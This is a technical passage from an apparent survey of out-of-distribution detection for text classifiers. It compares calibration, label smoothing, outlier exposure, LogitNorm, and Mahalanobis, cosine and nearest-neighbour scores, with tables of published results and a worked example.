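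Raising the temperature to 10 corrects a mistake if the first input is ID and the second is OOD, but causes one if it is the other way round. A temperature chosen to calibrate the model is therefore not necessarily the best one for detection. Methods that choose the temperature for detection often use much higher values, such as the 1,000 that ODIN uses for images.

On ID data, Desai and Durrett found best temperatures between 0.99 and 1.39, which are too low to reverse the order of the two inputs above. Temperatures this close to 1 can only reorder inputs whose MSPs are already fairly similar. This fits the very small gain from temperature scaling that Chen and colleagues found on text. A shared temperature doesn't change how the maximum logit ranks inputs, since it divides every score by the same number.

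### Confidence on OOD inputs

The ECE is an average over ID data, so it doesn't measure how a classifier behaves on other inputs. Two classifiers that give identical outputs for every banking query would have the same ECE, even if their outputs for questions about sports were completely different. Guo and colleagues state that they assume the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution.

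Desai and Durrett measured what happens when that assumption fails. They tested each model on a second dataset with the same kind of labels but different text, which is a background shift. These are their results for BERT:

| Task | Best T on ID data | Best T on shifted data | ECE on shifted data, no scaling | ECE on shifted data, scaled on ID data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1.20 | 1.41 | 7.0% | 3.6% |
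| Paraphrase | 1.34 | 2.91 | 8.5% | 7.2% |
| Continuation | 0.99 | 3.61 | 12.6% | 12.8% |

The temperature fitted on the ID data helped when the shifted data needed a similar one. On the continuation task, the ID temperature was close to 1, which means almost no scaling, while the shifted data needed a temperature of 3.61. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier large comparison that also found that accuracy and calibration both get worse under distribution shift.

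In a semantic shift, none of the classifier's labels is correct, so matching confidence to accuracy no longer makes sense. Kong and colleagues propose that the classifier should instead give every class the same probability. But in their experiment, BERT often assigned messages from the five newsgroups left out of training to one of the 15 known groups with high confidence. Familiar words may be part of the reason. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* describes earlier work in which models were overconfident about OOD texts that contained keywords from the training classes. A banking classifier might similarly be confident about "I lost at cards last night".

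A detector only needs confidence to be lower on OOD inputs than on ID inputs, even if both are close to 1.

### Far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a large group of networks, confidence rises when an input is extremely unusual.

A ReLU is a simple function inside a network that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. A network built from ReLUs and linear steps divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input x plus a constant:

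z = Vx + a

As x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. There, the logits are αVx + a, so the gaps between them grow linearly with α, and the probability of the class with the largest logit approaches 1.

Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every starting point x, under three conditions:

- The network consists of ReLUs (or a close variant) and linear steps. Convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling are allowed.
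- In the outer regions, no two rows of V are identical, because two classes with identical rows could stay level forever. The paper considers this very unlikely to fail in a normally trained network.
- Inputs can be arbitrarily large.

Dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't prevent this. If the gap grows by 0.1 for each unit of α, it reaches 10 at α = 100. With a temperature of 10, the network reaches the same confidence at α = 1,000. Hein and colleagues also prove that networks that compute their logits from the distances between the input and the training points give nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

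Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Transformers fit its assumptions even less well, because a sentence can't be scaled up as a numeric vector can, and attention isn't piecewise linear.

BERT also normalises h in its last step, which shifts and rescales the 768 numbers to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then applies a learned scale and offset. Before this learned adjustment, the vector always has a length of √768, or about 27.7. GPT-2 and LLaMA have a similar step before their output layer. Neither the hidden representation nor the logits can therefore grow without limit.

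However, this limit is too high to help much. Leaving out the constants, the gap between two logits is the dot product of h with the difference between two rows of W. If that difference has length 1 and h has length 27.7, a cosine of 0.36 between them is enough for a gap of 10, which gives an MSP of 0.99995 with two classes. An unusual sentence can't have an unusually long h, but its h can still point in a direction that the classification layer assigns to a known class with near certainty.

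### Calibration does not replace the threshold

A calibrated MSP still needs a threshold set from held-out ID scores, just like an uncalibrated MSP or a distance-based score. Suppose a detector instead rejects every input with a confidence below a round number such as 0.8. For ID inputs, a calibrated confidence of 0.8 means that the label is likely to be right about 80% of the time. This doesn't hold for OOD inputs, and the number of them that score above 0.8 is unknown.

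Developers who change the temperature also have to reset the threshold. With two classes and a logit gap of 2.2, the MSP is 0.90 at T = 1 but 0.75 at T = 2. A detector with its threshold still at 0.8 would now reject this input, although the input's position in the ranking has not changed.

### Label smoothing

Calibration after training can't reliably make a model less confident about OOD inputs, so several methods change the training itself. These methods are not post-hoc.

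Ordinary training sets the target probability to 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing lowers the correct label's target to 1 − α and splits the remaining α equally among the other labels. With 77 intents and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.9 for the correct intent and about 0.0013 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct intent's logit is about 6.5 higher than each of the others, whereas with ordinary targets it keeps falling as the gap grows.

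Desai and Durrett found that, on text, label smoothing made calibration worse on ID data. For example, BERT's ECE on the inference task rose from 2.5% to 7.1%. Smoothing usually improved calibration on shifted data, most of all for RoBERTa on the continuation task, where the ECE fell from 11.9% to 2.1%. *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (2022) reports the same pattern and finds that temperature scaling does not correct the miscalibration on ID data. Smoothing probably made the models underconfident on ID data because they were already close to calibrated there.

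Training that improves calibration under shift can worsen OOD detection. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that label smoothing improved accuracy and ECE but worsened OOD detection at every strength, with more smoothing doing more harm. The paper's explanation is that smoothing treats every training example as if it were partly OOD, by pulling its output towards equal probabilities. This lowers confidence on in-distribution inputs, where detection depends on high confidence.

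### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure also trains the model towards equal probabilities, but only on inputs that are not ID. Each training batch contains labelled ID examples and unlabelled outliers from some other dataset. The ID examples contribute the usual loss. For each outlier, the loss is

−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k

which is lowest when all K classes have a probability of 1/K. A weight λ determines how much the outliers count in the total.

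*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) tested the method on language tasks as well as images. It reports that outlier exposure improves OOD detection, and improves calibration when part of the test data is OOD. The method also directly trains the behaviour that MSP relies on.

Suitable outliers are hard to find. Hein and colleagues tried a similar loss with random noise images as outliers, but the network remained highly confident about images close to the noise. They then had to search for the most confident point near each noise image and train on that instead. For a banking assistant, unrelated text is easy to collect, but the model may not learn much from it about near-OOD requests for banking services that aren't on the list. Those requests are expensive to collect, as the crowd workers' low success rate at writing out-of-scope requests showed.

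Kong and colleagues generate text outliers from the training data instead of collecting them. They take the vectors that represent a training sentence's tokens and move them a fairly large fixed distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The resulting points don't need to match real sentences, because they are supposed to lie outside the data. The training loss then penalises confident outputs at these points. The method also blends pairs of training sentences, along with their labels, to improve calibration on ID data.

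They report that this method beat temperature scaling and label smoothing on six text datasets, in both ECE and OOD detection. But their main detection measure averages performance over confidence thresholds from 0 to 0.5. They chose it because AUROC ignores how high the confidences are. A model that ranks inputs perfectly but gives OOD inputs a confidence of 0.9 would do badly on this measure. The result therefore matters mainly to developers who want a low threshold fixed in advance.

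### LogitNorm

*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same observation as Guo and colleagues, that a network can lower its loss without improving its predictions. Doubling logits of 4, 2 and 1 to 8, 4 and 2 leaves the predicted class unchanged but reduces the loss for a correct prediction from 0.17 to 0.02. Wei and colleagues found that ordinary training keeps making the logits larger for both ID and OOD images.

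Their method, LogitNorm, removes this shortcut. During training, it treats the logits as a vector z, divides them by the vector's length ‖z‖ and a constant τ, and applies the usual loss to the result:

loss = −log [ exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σ_k exp(z_k / (τ‖z‖)) ]

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 now have the same loss as logits of 8, 4 and 2, so training can reduce the loss only by changing the direction of the logit vector. After training, the detector computes MSP from the original logits, without the division.

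On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm lowered the average FPR@95 of MSP from 49.5% to 15.7%. The length of the logits also became much more informative, even though the loss doesn't depend on it. With ordinary training, the average length was 12.8 for ID images and 10.9 for photographs of house numbers. With LogitNorm, the averages were 1.48 and 0.49. A penalty on long logits made them short for both kinds of image, and detection became worse than with ordinary training.

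The same model had an ECE of 67%, compared with 3.2% for ordinary training. It is extremely underconfident because, with ten classes and logits of length 1.48, MSP can't exceed about 0.35, yet the model is right about 95% of the time. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.4%, slightly better than the 0.7% for ordinary training with the same correction. This is strong evidence that good detection does not require calibrated probabilities on ID data.

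### Extended LogitNorm

In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that LogitNorm makes the hidden representations h of the training data vary mostly along a few directions, leaving little information in the others. They attribute this to the division by the length of the logits, ‖z‖. Because ‖z‖ is roughly proportional to the length of h, LogitNorm in effect scales each example by its distance from the origin.

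Extended LogitNorm scales by the distance from the decision boundaries instead. The boundary between two classes is where their logits are equal. If c is the predicted class, the average distance from h to its boundaries with the other classes is

D(h) = (1 / (K − 1)) · Σ_{k≠c} (z_c − z_k) / ‖w_c − w_k‖

This score is close to LogitGap, the average gap between the top logit and the others, but it divides each gap by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. The training loss divides the logits by D(h), so there is no constant τ to choose.

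The table gives the FPR@95 of MSP after training with each loss. ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K are versions of ImageNet with 200 and 1,000 classes.

| Training data | OOD inputs | Ordinary loss | LogitNorm | Extended LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 48.17% | 29.34% | 26.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 31.72% | 13.81% | 13.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 54.80% | 62.89% | 59.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 58.70% | 53.61% | 46.86% |
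| ImageNet-200 | near | 54.82% | 56.46% | 54.99% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 35.43% | 26.11% | 25.08% |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 65.68% | 68.56% | 64.54% |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 51.45% | 31.32% | 27.74% |

The paper highlights a drop from 51.45% to 27.74% on ImageNet-1K, but this is relative to ordinary cross-entropy training, and LogitNorm had already achieved most of the improvement. For near OOD, the extended version of LogitNorm is clearly better than ordinary training only on CIFAR-10, and it is worse on CIFAR-100.

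On CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues' method has an ECE of 1.8% if the logits are divided by D(h) at test time as well as in training. On the original logits, its ECE is 26.7%, against 3.3% for ordinary training. These results contradict their claim that the method has the lowest ECE whatever the loss or scaling.

Both papers tested only images, and there is reason to doubt that their results carry over to text. LogitNorm seems to work largely by making the logits shorter for OOD inputs, which an image network can do by making h shorter. In a transformer, normalisation keeps the length of h nearly fixed, so only a change in its direction could shorten the logits.

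Changing the loss also affects distance-based scores, because it changes h as well as W. In Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, Extended LogitNorm lowered the far-OOD FPR@95 of a nearest-neighbour score, which does not use the logits, from 24.3% to 15.2%.

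## Distance-based scores: Mahalanobis, cosine and nearest neighbours

A distance-based score measures how far a new representation h lies from reference points derived from the training data. The Mahalanobis, cosine and nearest-neighbour scores all do this without a classification layer. The Mahalanobis score reduces the training data to one mean per class and a single covariance matrix, while the other two keep every training vector.

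### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the method for image classifiers. Applied to text, it has five steps:

1. Run the trained model on all N training sentences and collect h for each.
2. For each class c, average the vectors of its sentences. This gives the class mean μ_c.
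3. Subtract from every h_i the mean of its own class, and compute the covariance of these deviations over all classes together: S = (1/N) Σ_i (h_i − μ_{y_i})(h_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ
4. Invert S.
5. For a new input, compute the distance from h to every class mean and keep the smallest, with a minus sign so that higher means more in-distribution:

M(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

This is the squared distance, which ranks inputs in the same order as the distance itself.

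The inverse covariance measures each deviation against the spread of the training data in that direction. Suppose h had only two numbers, each with a variance of 1 within a class, and that they usually rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.9. An input that is 1 above the class mean on both numbers has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.05. An input that is 1 above on the first and 1 below on the second is equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 20 because training examples almost never deviate that way.

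In Lee and colleagues' test with a CIFAR-10 classifier and photographs of house numbers, the last-layer Mahalanobis score had an FPR@95 of 45.5%, against 67.5% for MSP. Combining several layers and slightly changing the input image reduced this to 3.6%, the paper's best result on this pair. The input change has the same problem with text as ODIN's.

### What the Gaussian assumption buys

Lee and colleagues assume that the vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and that all classes share the covariance S. The logarithm of the density of h under class c is then a constant minus half the squared distance to μ_c. The constant is the same for every class, so the nearest class is also the one under which h is most likely, and the score ranks inputs by that density. (Under the same assumptions, the class probabilities take the form of a softmax over linear functions of h, which is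 why the paper expected the assumption to suit softmax classifiers.)

Sharing one covariance across intents also reduces the data needed per intent. CLINC150 has 100 training sentences per intent, and the deviations of 100 vectors from their mean span at most 99 directions. When h has 768 numbers, a separate covariance for each intent therefore could not be inverted. Pooling all 15,000 sentences removes this problem.

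Real representations don't fit the Gaussian assumption well. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested whether an image classifier's vectors follow a Gaussian distribution within each class, and the test rejected this for each class. The Mahalanobis score can still separate ID from OOD inputs when the assumption fails, but it no longer measures density.

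### Too few examples

With one training example per class, the class mean is that example. Every training example's deviation from its class mean is therefore zero, so the covariance matrix S contains only zeros and lacks the inverse that the Mahalanobis score needs. The cosine score still works because it needs only a stored vector to compare with.

The problem can persist with more than two examples per class. With N examples in K classes, the deviations span at most N − K directions, because those within each class sum to zero. S has an inverse only if they span as many directions as h has numbers. For 77 banking intents with ten examples each, the limit is 770 − 77 = 693, which is less than the 768 numbers in h. With eleven examples each, the limit is 770, which is just enough in principle. Even then, S is likely to be *ill-conditioned*, meaning that some estimated variances are tiny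 and inverting them turns small estimation errors into very large weights. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) point out this difficulty for small datasets in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*.

A common repair is to add a small constant to the diagonal of S before inverting it. With one example per class, this makes S a multiple of the identity matrix, so the score ranks inputs by their Euclidean distance to the nearest training example. The repaired method is then a nearest-neighbour score, and the covariance contributes nothing. (A later section gives measured results with very few examples.)

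### A single mean, without labels

Developers who have training texts but no labels can compute one mean and one covariance over the whole set. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2021) does this for BERT and RoBERTa. It computes the Mahalanobis distance at each of the 12 layers, then weights the 12 distances using a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training data.

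Ignoring labels adds the spread between classes to the covariance. Suppose a one-dimensional feature has one class centred at −1 and another at +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. An input at 0 is four standard deviations from both classes, so its class-wise squared distance is 16. But it lies exactly at the overall mean, so the single-mean version gives it the highest possible score.

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) found this version weak on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, its AUROC was 0.529, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, compared with 0.749 for the class-wise version.

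### Relative Mahalanobis

The class-wise version has trouble with near OOD inputs too, and Ren and colleagues explain why by splitting the distance into independent directions. If λ_d is the variance of the training data in direction d, and l_d is the input's deviation in that direction, the squared distance is

Σ_d l_d² / λ_d

Every direction contributes to the distance, whether or not it helps to tell ID from OOD. In the CIFAR experiment, OOD images had larger distances than ID images in the 120 directions with the greatest variance and about the same distances in the rest. Those uninformative directions added a large, noisy amount to the total distance for both ID and OOD images.

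They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 1,024 dimensions. Only the first dimension was informative, with ID classes at −1 and +1, OOD inputs around −3 and +3, and a standard deviation of 0.25. An OOD input is then typically eight standard deviations from its nearest class, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. The other 1,023 dimensions add about 1,023 to every input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45. Because the 64 is not much larger than this random variation, the AUROC was only 0.831, although the first dimension alone separates ID from OOD inputs perfectly.

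Relative Mahalanobis subtracts a background distance, MD_0, which is the single-mean distance from the label-free version:

RM(x) = −min_c [MD_c(x) − MD_0(x)]

In directions where all classes have the same mean, the two distances are nearly equal and cancel when subtracted. The subtraction raised the AUROC to 1 in the artificial example and from 0.749 to 0.810 on CIFAR. Keeping only the highest-variance directions reached 0.797 on CIFAR, but only with the best number of directions, which developers would have to know in advance.

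The subtraction can also remove useful evidence. If an OOD text is unusual only in a direction that all classes share, such as one that reflects style, both distances grow by about the same amount, so the relative score hardly changes.

Ren and colleagues tested BERT on CLINC150 and on DNA sequences from bacteria, where ten bacterial classes were ID and 60 others were OOD. Each model was evaluated before and after fine-tuning:

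| Data and model | Mahalanobis (AUROC) | Relative (AUROC) | MSP (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, pre-trained | 0.755 | 0.920 | none |
| CLINC150, fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| DNA, pre-trained | 0.485 | 0.604 | none |
| DNA, fine-tuned | 0.559 | 0.720 | 0.720 |

On CLINC150, the relative Mahalanobis score helps a great deal before fine-tuning but not afterwards. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the shared features from h. On DNA, fine-tuning evidently doesn't remove enough of them, and even the relative score only ties with MSP.

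Plain Mahalanobis was also unstable during training on DNA. With a convolutional network, its AUROC peaked at 0.662 early on and then fell to 0.531. Classification accuracy on test data rose from 82.2% to 85.7% over the same period, so choosing the most accurate checkpoint would have given a poor detector.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance in the Mahalanobis score and reports that this raised average near-OOD AUROC on images from 0.688 to 0.798.

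### Cosine and nearest-neighbour scores

The cosine score compares the direction of h with that of every stored training vector and keeps the highest similarity:

cosine(x) = max_i (h · h_i) / (‖h‖ · ‖h_i‖)

It needs no labels, class means or covariance, and assumes no particular distribution. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (2021) proposed it for text, although Mahalanobis did best on average in that paper's experiments. *VI-OOD* (Zhan, Liu and Wu, 2024) compares new inputs with validation vectors instead of training vectors, so there are usually fewer vectors to store.

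The nearest-neighbour score from Sun and colleagues first divides every vector by its length, giving z = h/‖h‖. It then measures the Euclidean distance to the k-th nearest training vector:

kNN(x) = −‖z − z_(k)‖

For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. With k = 1, the nearest-neighbour score therefore ranks inputs exactly as the cosine score does. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single odd or mislabelled training example, which could otherwise make similar OOD inputs look in-distribution.

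Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. These values don't transfer directly to intent data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, but CLINC150 has 100 sentences per intent, so at k = 200 the nearest neighbours of even a typical request would have to include sentences from other intents.

On the same CIFAR-10 network, the nearest-neighbour score had a lower average FPR@95 than Mahalanobis:

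| OOD images | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 9.24% | 27.97% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 67.73% | 18.50% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 6.02% | 24.68% |
| Textures | 23.21% | 26.74% |
| Places (Places365) | 83.50% | 47.84% |
| Average | 37.94% | 29.15% |

Mahalanobis beat the nearest-neighbour score on three of the five datasets, but its average was worse because it did very poorly on the other two. Sun and colleagues take the average as evidence for dropping the Gaussian assumption. The safer reading is that the nearest-neighbour score is more consistent.

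### Dividing by the length first

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found the opposite order on average. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets, FPR@95 was 42.5% for Mahalanobis and 48.9% for the nearest-neighbour score. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) reports that earlier work had numerical problems with Mahalanobis at the scale of 1,000 classes. The ImageNet classifiers have that many, so a large number of classes evidently doesn't rule the method out.

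Mahalanobis did very well on some of the 44 models and badly on others that classified just as accurately. Müller and Hein trace this to the length of h. If each class were Gaussian with a shared covariance, the lengths within a class would be nearly equal, because random variations largely average out over many dimensions. In the models where Mahalanobis failed, lengths varied widely within and between classes. Inputs with a long h had large distances and those with a short h had small ones, whether ID or OOD. Detectors therefore accepted some images that should have been easy to reject, such as plain black ones, which cause little activity in the network.

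The fix, Mahalanobis++, divides every h by its length before computing the means and covariance, and does the same for new inputs. Average FPR@95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The relative version improved less, from 41.8% to 38.9%. On one model, SwinV2-B, FPR@95 for a carefully cleaned OOD dataset fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Only three of the 44 models got worse with Mahalanobis++, and two of those were trained with a recipe that already produced vectors of fairly even length.

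These results are for images. The gain may be smaller for a text model that normalises h in its last step, because there is probably less variation in length to remove. Averaging over tokens can bring the variation back, since the average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves.

### Which vector stands for the text

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude from their image experiments that the learned representation largely determines which score works. With text, developers first have to decide which token and layer to take the vector from.

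For BERT-style encoders, one alternative to the vector of the classification token, [CLS], is the average of all token vectors, since each can depend on the whole text. Xu and colleagues consider both. In a left-to-right model, only the last token's vector covers the whole text, because each vector reflects only its own token and the ones before it.

The choice of layer can matter more. Xu and colleagues found no single layer that worked well for every OOD dataset. They cite earlier work in which lower layers of BERT captured surface features such as wording, middle layers captured syntax, and upper layers captured meaning. An OOD text can differ in any of these.

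Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned a 24-layer RoBERTa on SST-2 and tested it with 20 Newsgroups as the out-of-distribution data. Cosine, Mahalanobis, MSP and energy all worked best in the middle of the network, around layers 9 to 13, and less well at the last layer. They argue that training for classification discards information that detection could use. However, the result comes from a single far-OOD pair, and newsgroup messages have a distinctive layout that middle layers may preserve better. It would be risky to choose layer 12 for a near-OOD banking task on this evidence.

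### Combining layers

Since developers don't know how future OOD inputs will differ, several methods use all the layers. Lee and colleagues compute a Mahalanobis score at each layer and sum the scores using weights learned on validation data. In the test with house numbers, this alone lowered FPR@95 from 45.5% to 8.5%.

Colombo and colleagues instead average the vectors from all layers and score the result once. They replace Mahalanobis distance with a *data depth*, a measure of how central a point is in a set. Their method projects the training vectors of the predicted class onto many random directions. For each direction, it computes the share of training vectors on whichever side of the new input has fewer of them. This share is near one half for a central input and near zero for an outlying one. The method does not require an inverse covariance matrix, and they report an AUROC about 3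 percentage points above earlier methods.

Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, compute a score at every layer before combining the layers. In a 12-layer model, a new input therefore has a list of 12 cosine scores. They do the same for the training sentences, then use an anomaly detector, which needs no OOD examples, to judge whether the new list looks like the training lists. For Mahalanobis scores, they make one list per class and keep the result for the best-fitting class.

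They tested this on fine-tuned versions of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, with about 180 pairs of ID and OOD datasets in four languages and between 2 and 150 classes. These are average AUROCs:

| How the layers are used | Cosine | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Plain average of layer scores | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Isolation forest | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Data depth | 0.99 | 0.81 |

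An isolation forest splits the data at random and measures how quickly an input ends up alone. MSP and energy both had an AUROC of 0.83 in the same tests. With cosine and data depth, the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs fell from 22% to 2%. (This is not FPR@95 as defined earlier.)

Plain averaging across layers probably hurts the Mahalanobis score because its distances can have very different scales at different layers, so a few layers dominate the average, whereas cosines always lie between −1 and 1.

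The 0.99 deserves some caution because the paper's formulas, read literally, compare each training sentence with a set that includes the sentence itself. Its highest cosine is then 1 at every layer, which makes all the training lists identical. An implementation should leave each sentence out of its own comparison. Darrin and colleagues also say that combining layers brings no significant improvement on images, which is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' result on house numbers.

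### Storage and computing time

For CLINC150, with 150 classes and 15,000 training sentences, the detectors have to store this many numbers:

| What is stored | h of size 768 | h of size 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | 115,200 | 614,400 |
| Shared covariance | 589,824 | 16,777,216 |
| Mahalanobis, total | 705,024 | 17,391,616 |
| All vectors, for cosine or nearest neighbours | 11,520,000 | 61,440,000 |
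| Logit-based score | 0 | 0 |

When h has size 768 and each number takes four bytes, the Mahalanobis score needs about 3 MB of storage and the nearest-neighbour score needs 46 MB. At size 4,096, typical of language models with around 7 billion parameters, they need about 70 MB and 246 MB. The Mahalanobis covariance matrix grows with the square of the size of h, while the vectors stored for the nearest-neighbour score grow in proportion to that size and the number of examples. With only ten examples per class, the nearest-neighbour score would store 6.1 million numbers at size 4,096, about a third as many as Mahalanobis.

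Using every layer multiplies these figures. Cosine scores at 12 layers of size 768 require storing 138 million numbers, more than the roughly 110 million parameters of BERT. Darrin and colleagues' Mahalanobis formula uses a separate covariance matrix for each class and layer, which would require about 1.06 billion numbers.

Both kinds of distance-based detector need one pass of the model over the training data before deployment. Mahalanobis also requires inverting the covariance matrix, and Colombo and colleagues note that the number of operations this takes grows with the cube of the size of h. That is about 0.45 billion operations at size 768 and 69 billion at size 4,096, but developers do the inversion only once.

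For each new input, the Mahalanobis score takes roughly 0.7 million multiplications with 768-dimensional embeddings and class means transformed in advance. An exhaustive nearest-neighbour search takes about 11.5 million. BERT needs about a billion to process a 12-token query, so even the exhaustive search adds only around 1%. For much larger collections, Sun and colleagues point to approximate methods that search billions of stored images in milliseconds.

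A logit-based score is cheaper still, since MSP needs only a softmax over the 150 logits that the classifier has already computed.

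## What each family misses, and what combining them recovers

Under the Gaussian assumption behind the Mahalanobis score, the distance includes a single term that the logits lack, so the Mahalanobis score and MSP make different mistakes. Hybrid scores combine both signals by adding some version of this term back to the logits.

### From distances to logits

Suppose that Lee and colleagues' Gaussian assumption holds and that all classes are equally common. The log-likelihood of h under class k is then a constant minus half of D_k, the squared Mahalanobis distance from h to the class mean μ_k. Multiplying this half out gives three terms:

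−½ D_k = μ_kᵀ S⁻¹ h − ½ μ_kᵀ S⁻¹ μ_k − ½ hᵀ S⁻¹ h

The first two terms have the same form as one row of a classification layer: a weight vector w_k = S⁻¹ μ_k multiplied by h, plus a constant b_k = −½ μ_kᵀ S⁻¹ μ_k. Together they are the logit z_k of an ideal classifier for these classes, so

−½ D_k = z_k − ½ hᵀ S⁻¹ h

The last term is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it. The classifier can therefore assign the right probabilities without computing ½ hᵀS⁻¹h. MSP loses this term, which the Mahalanobis score keeps.

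The maximum logit and energy also lack it, because they too depend only on the logits. Averaging the densities of the classes gives the density of the training data as a whole:

log p(h) = energy(x) − ½ hᵀ S⁻¹ h + constant

So even in this ideal case, energy on its own is not the log-density of the representations.

A real classifier learns W from the labels, and the rows of W need not equal S⁻¹μ_k. But no choice of W could replace the missing term, because that term is quadratic in h and the logits are linear in h. The banking classifier's 77 logits are also unaffected by changes in h along at least 691 of 768 independent directions.

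### One classifier, six inputs

For example, suppose h has three numbers and there are two classes, with means (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). Within each class, the three numbers vary independently, with variances of 4, 4 and 1. The formulas above then give logits of h₁ − 2 and h₂ − 2, so the third number affects neither. Because the classes overlap, even this ideal classifier is right only about 92% of the time. But its probabilities are exact, so it is perfectly calibrated on ID data.

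Both detectors need a threshold. For Gaussian data, the squared distance to the class mean follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each number in h, as *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* (2023) points out. With three degrees of freedom, 95% of values lie below 7.81, so the distance detector rejects inputs whose squared distance is above 7.81. It accepts slightly more than 95% of ID inputs because some lie closer to the other class's mean. For MSP, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about 0.62.

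| Input | h | MSP | Squared distance | MSP detector | Distance detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ID | (4, 0, 0) | 0.982 | 0 | accepts | accepts |
| Ambiguous ID | (2, 2, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | rejects | accepts |
| OOD, in a direction the logits ignore | (4, 0, 6) | 0.982 | 36 | accepts | rejects |
| OOD, far along a class direction | (12, 0, 0) | 0.999994 | 16 | accepts | rejects |
| Known class, harmless change of style | (4, 0, 3) | 0.982 | 9 | accepts | rejects |
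| OOD, same representation as a typical ID input | (4, 0, 0) | 0.982 | 0 | accepts | accepts |

The ambiguous input lies halfway between the two means, where ID inputs are not unusual, so the distance detector is right to accept it. MSP rejects it because either label could be correct. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the Mahalanobis method does not account for this kind of uncertainty, and suggests using the ratio of the distances to the two nearest classes. A ratio near one means the input is about equally far from both. The ratio is exactly one for the ambiguous input and zero for the typical input.

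The input at (4, 0, 6) has the same logits as the typical input, so MSP, maximum logit and energy can't distinguish the two. At (12, 0, 0), the logits are misleading because the gap between them grows from 4 to 12, which pushes MSP almost to 1, and energy rises from 2.0 to 10.0. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) similarly describes how a softmax layer can learn where classes overlap but does not, on its own, become less confident far from the training data.

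The distance detector wrongly rejects (4, 0, 3) if the third number reflects spelling or tone. The input is then an ordinary request in an unusual style, and the classifier labels it correctly. The distance accounts for how much h varies in each direction, but not for whether that direction matters for the labels.

In the last row, the encoder gives an OOD input the same representation as a typical ID input, so every score computed from h or from the logits is the same for both.

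This classifier is already perfectly calibrated, so calibrating it after training would not correct any of MSP's mistakes. The distance score looks better here than it would in practice because h has only three numbers. If h had 768, random variation in the other directions would hide most inputs that are six standard deviations out in just one direction, as in Ren and colleagues' artificial data. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs would catch only about a fifth of such inputs.

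### The argument that both families answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that changing the scoring rule can't fix these problems, because a classifier learns to tell the known classes apart and doesn't have to learn what separates them from everything else. Most of their evidence comes from image classifiers.

One of their experiments closely matches the last row of the table. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They used photographs of dogs as OOD inputs. The representations of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

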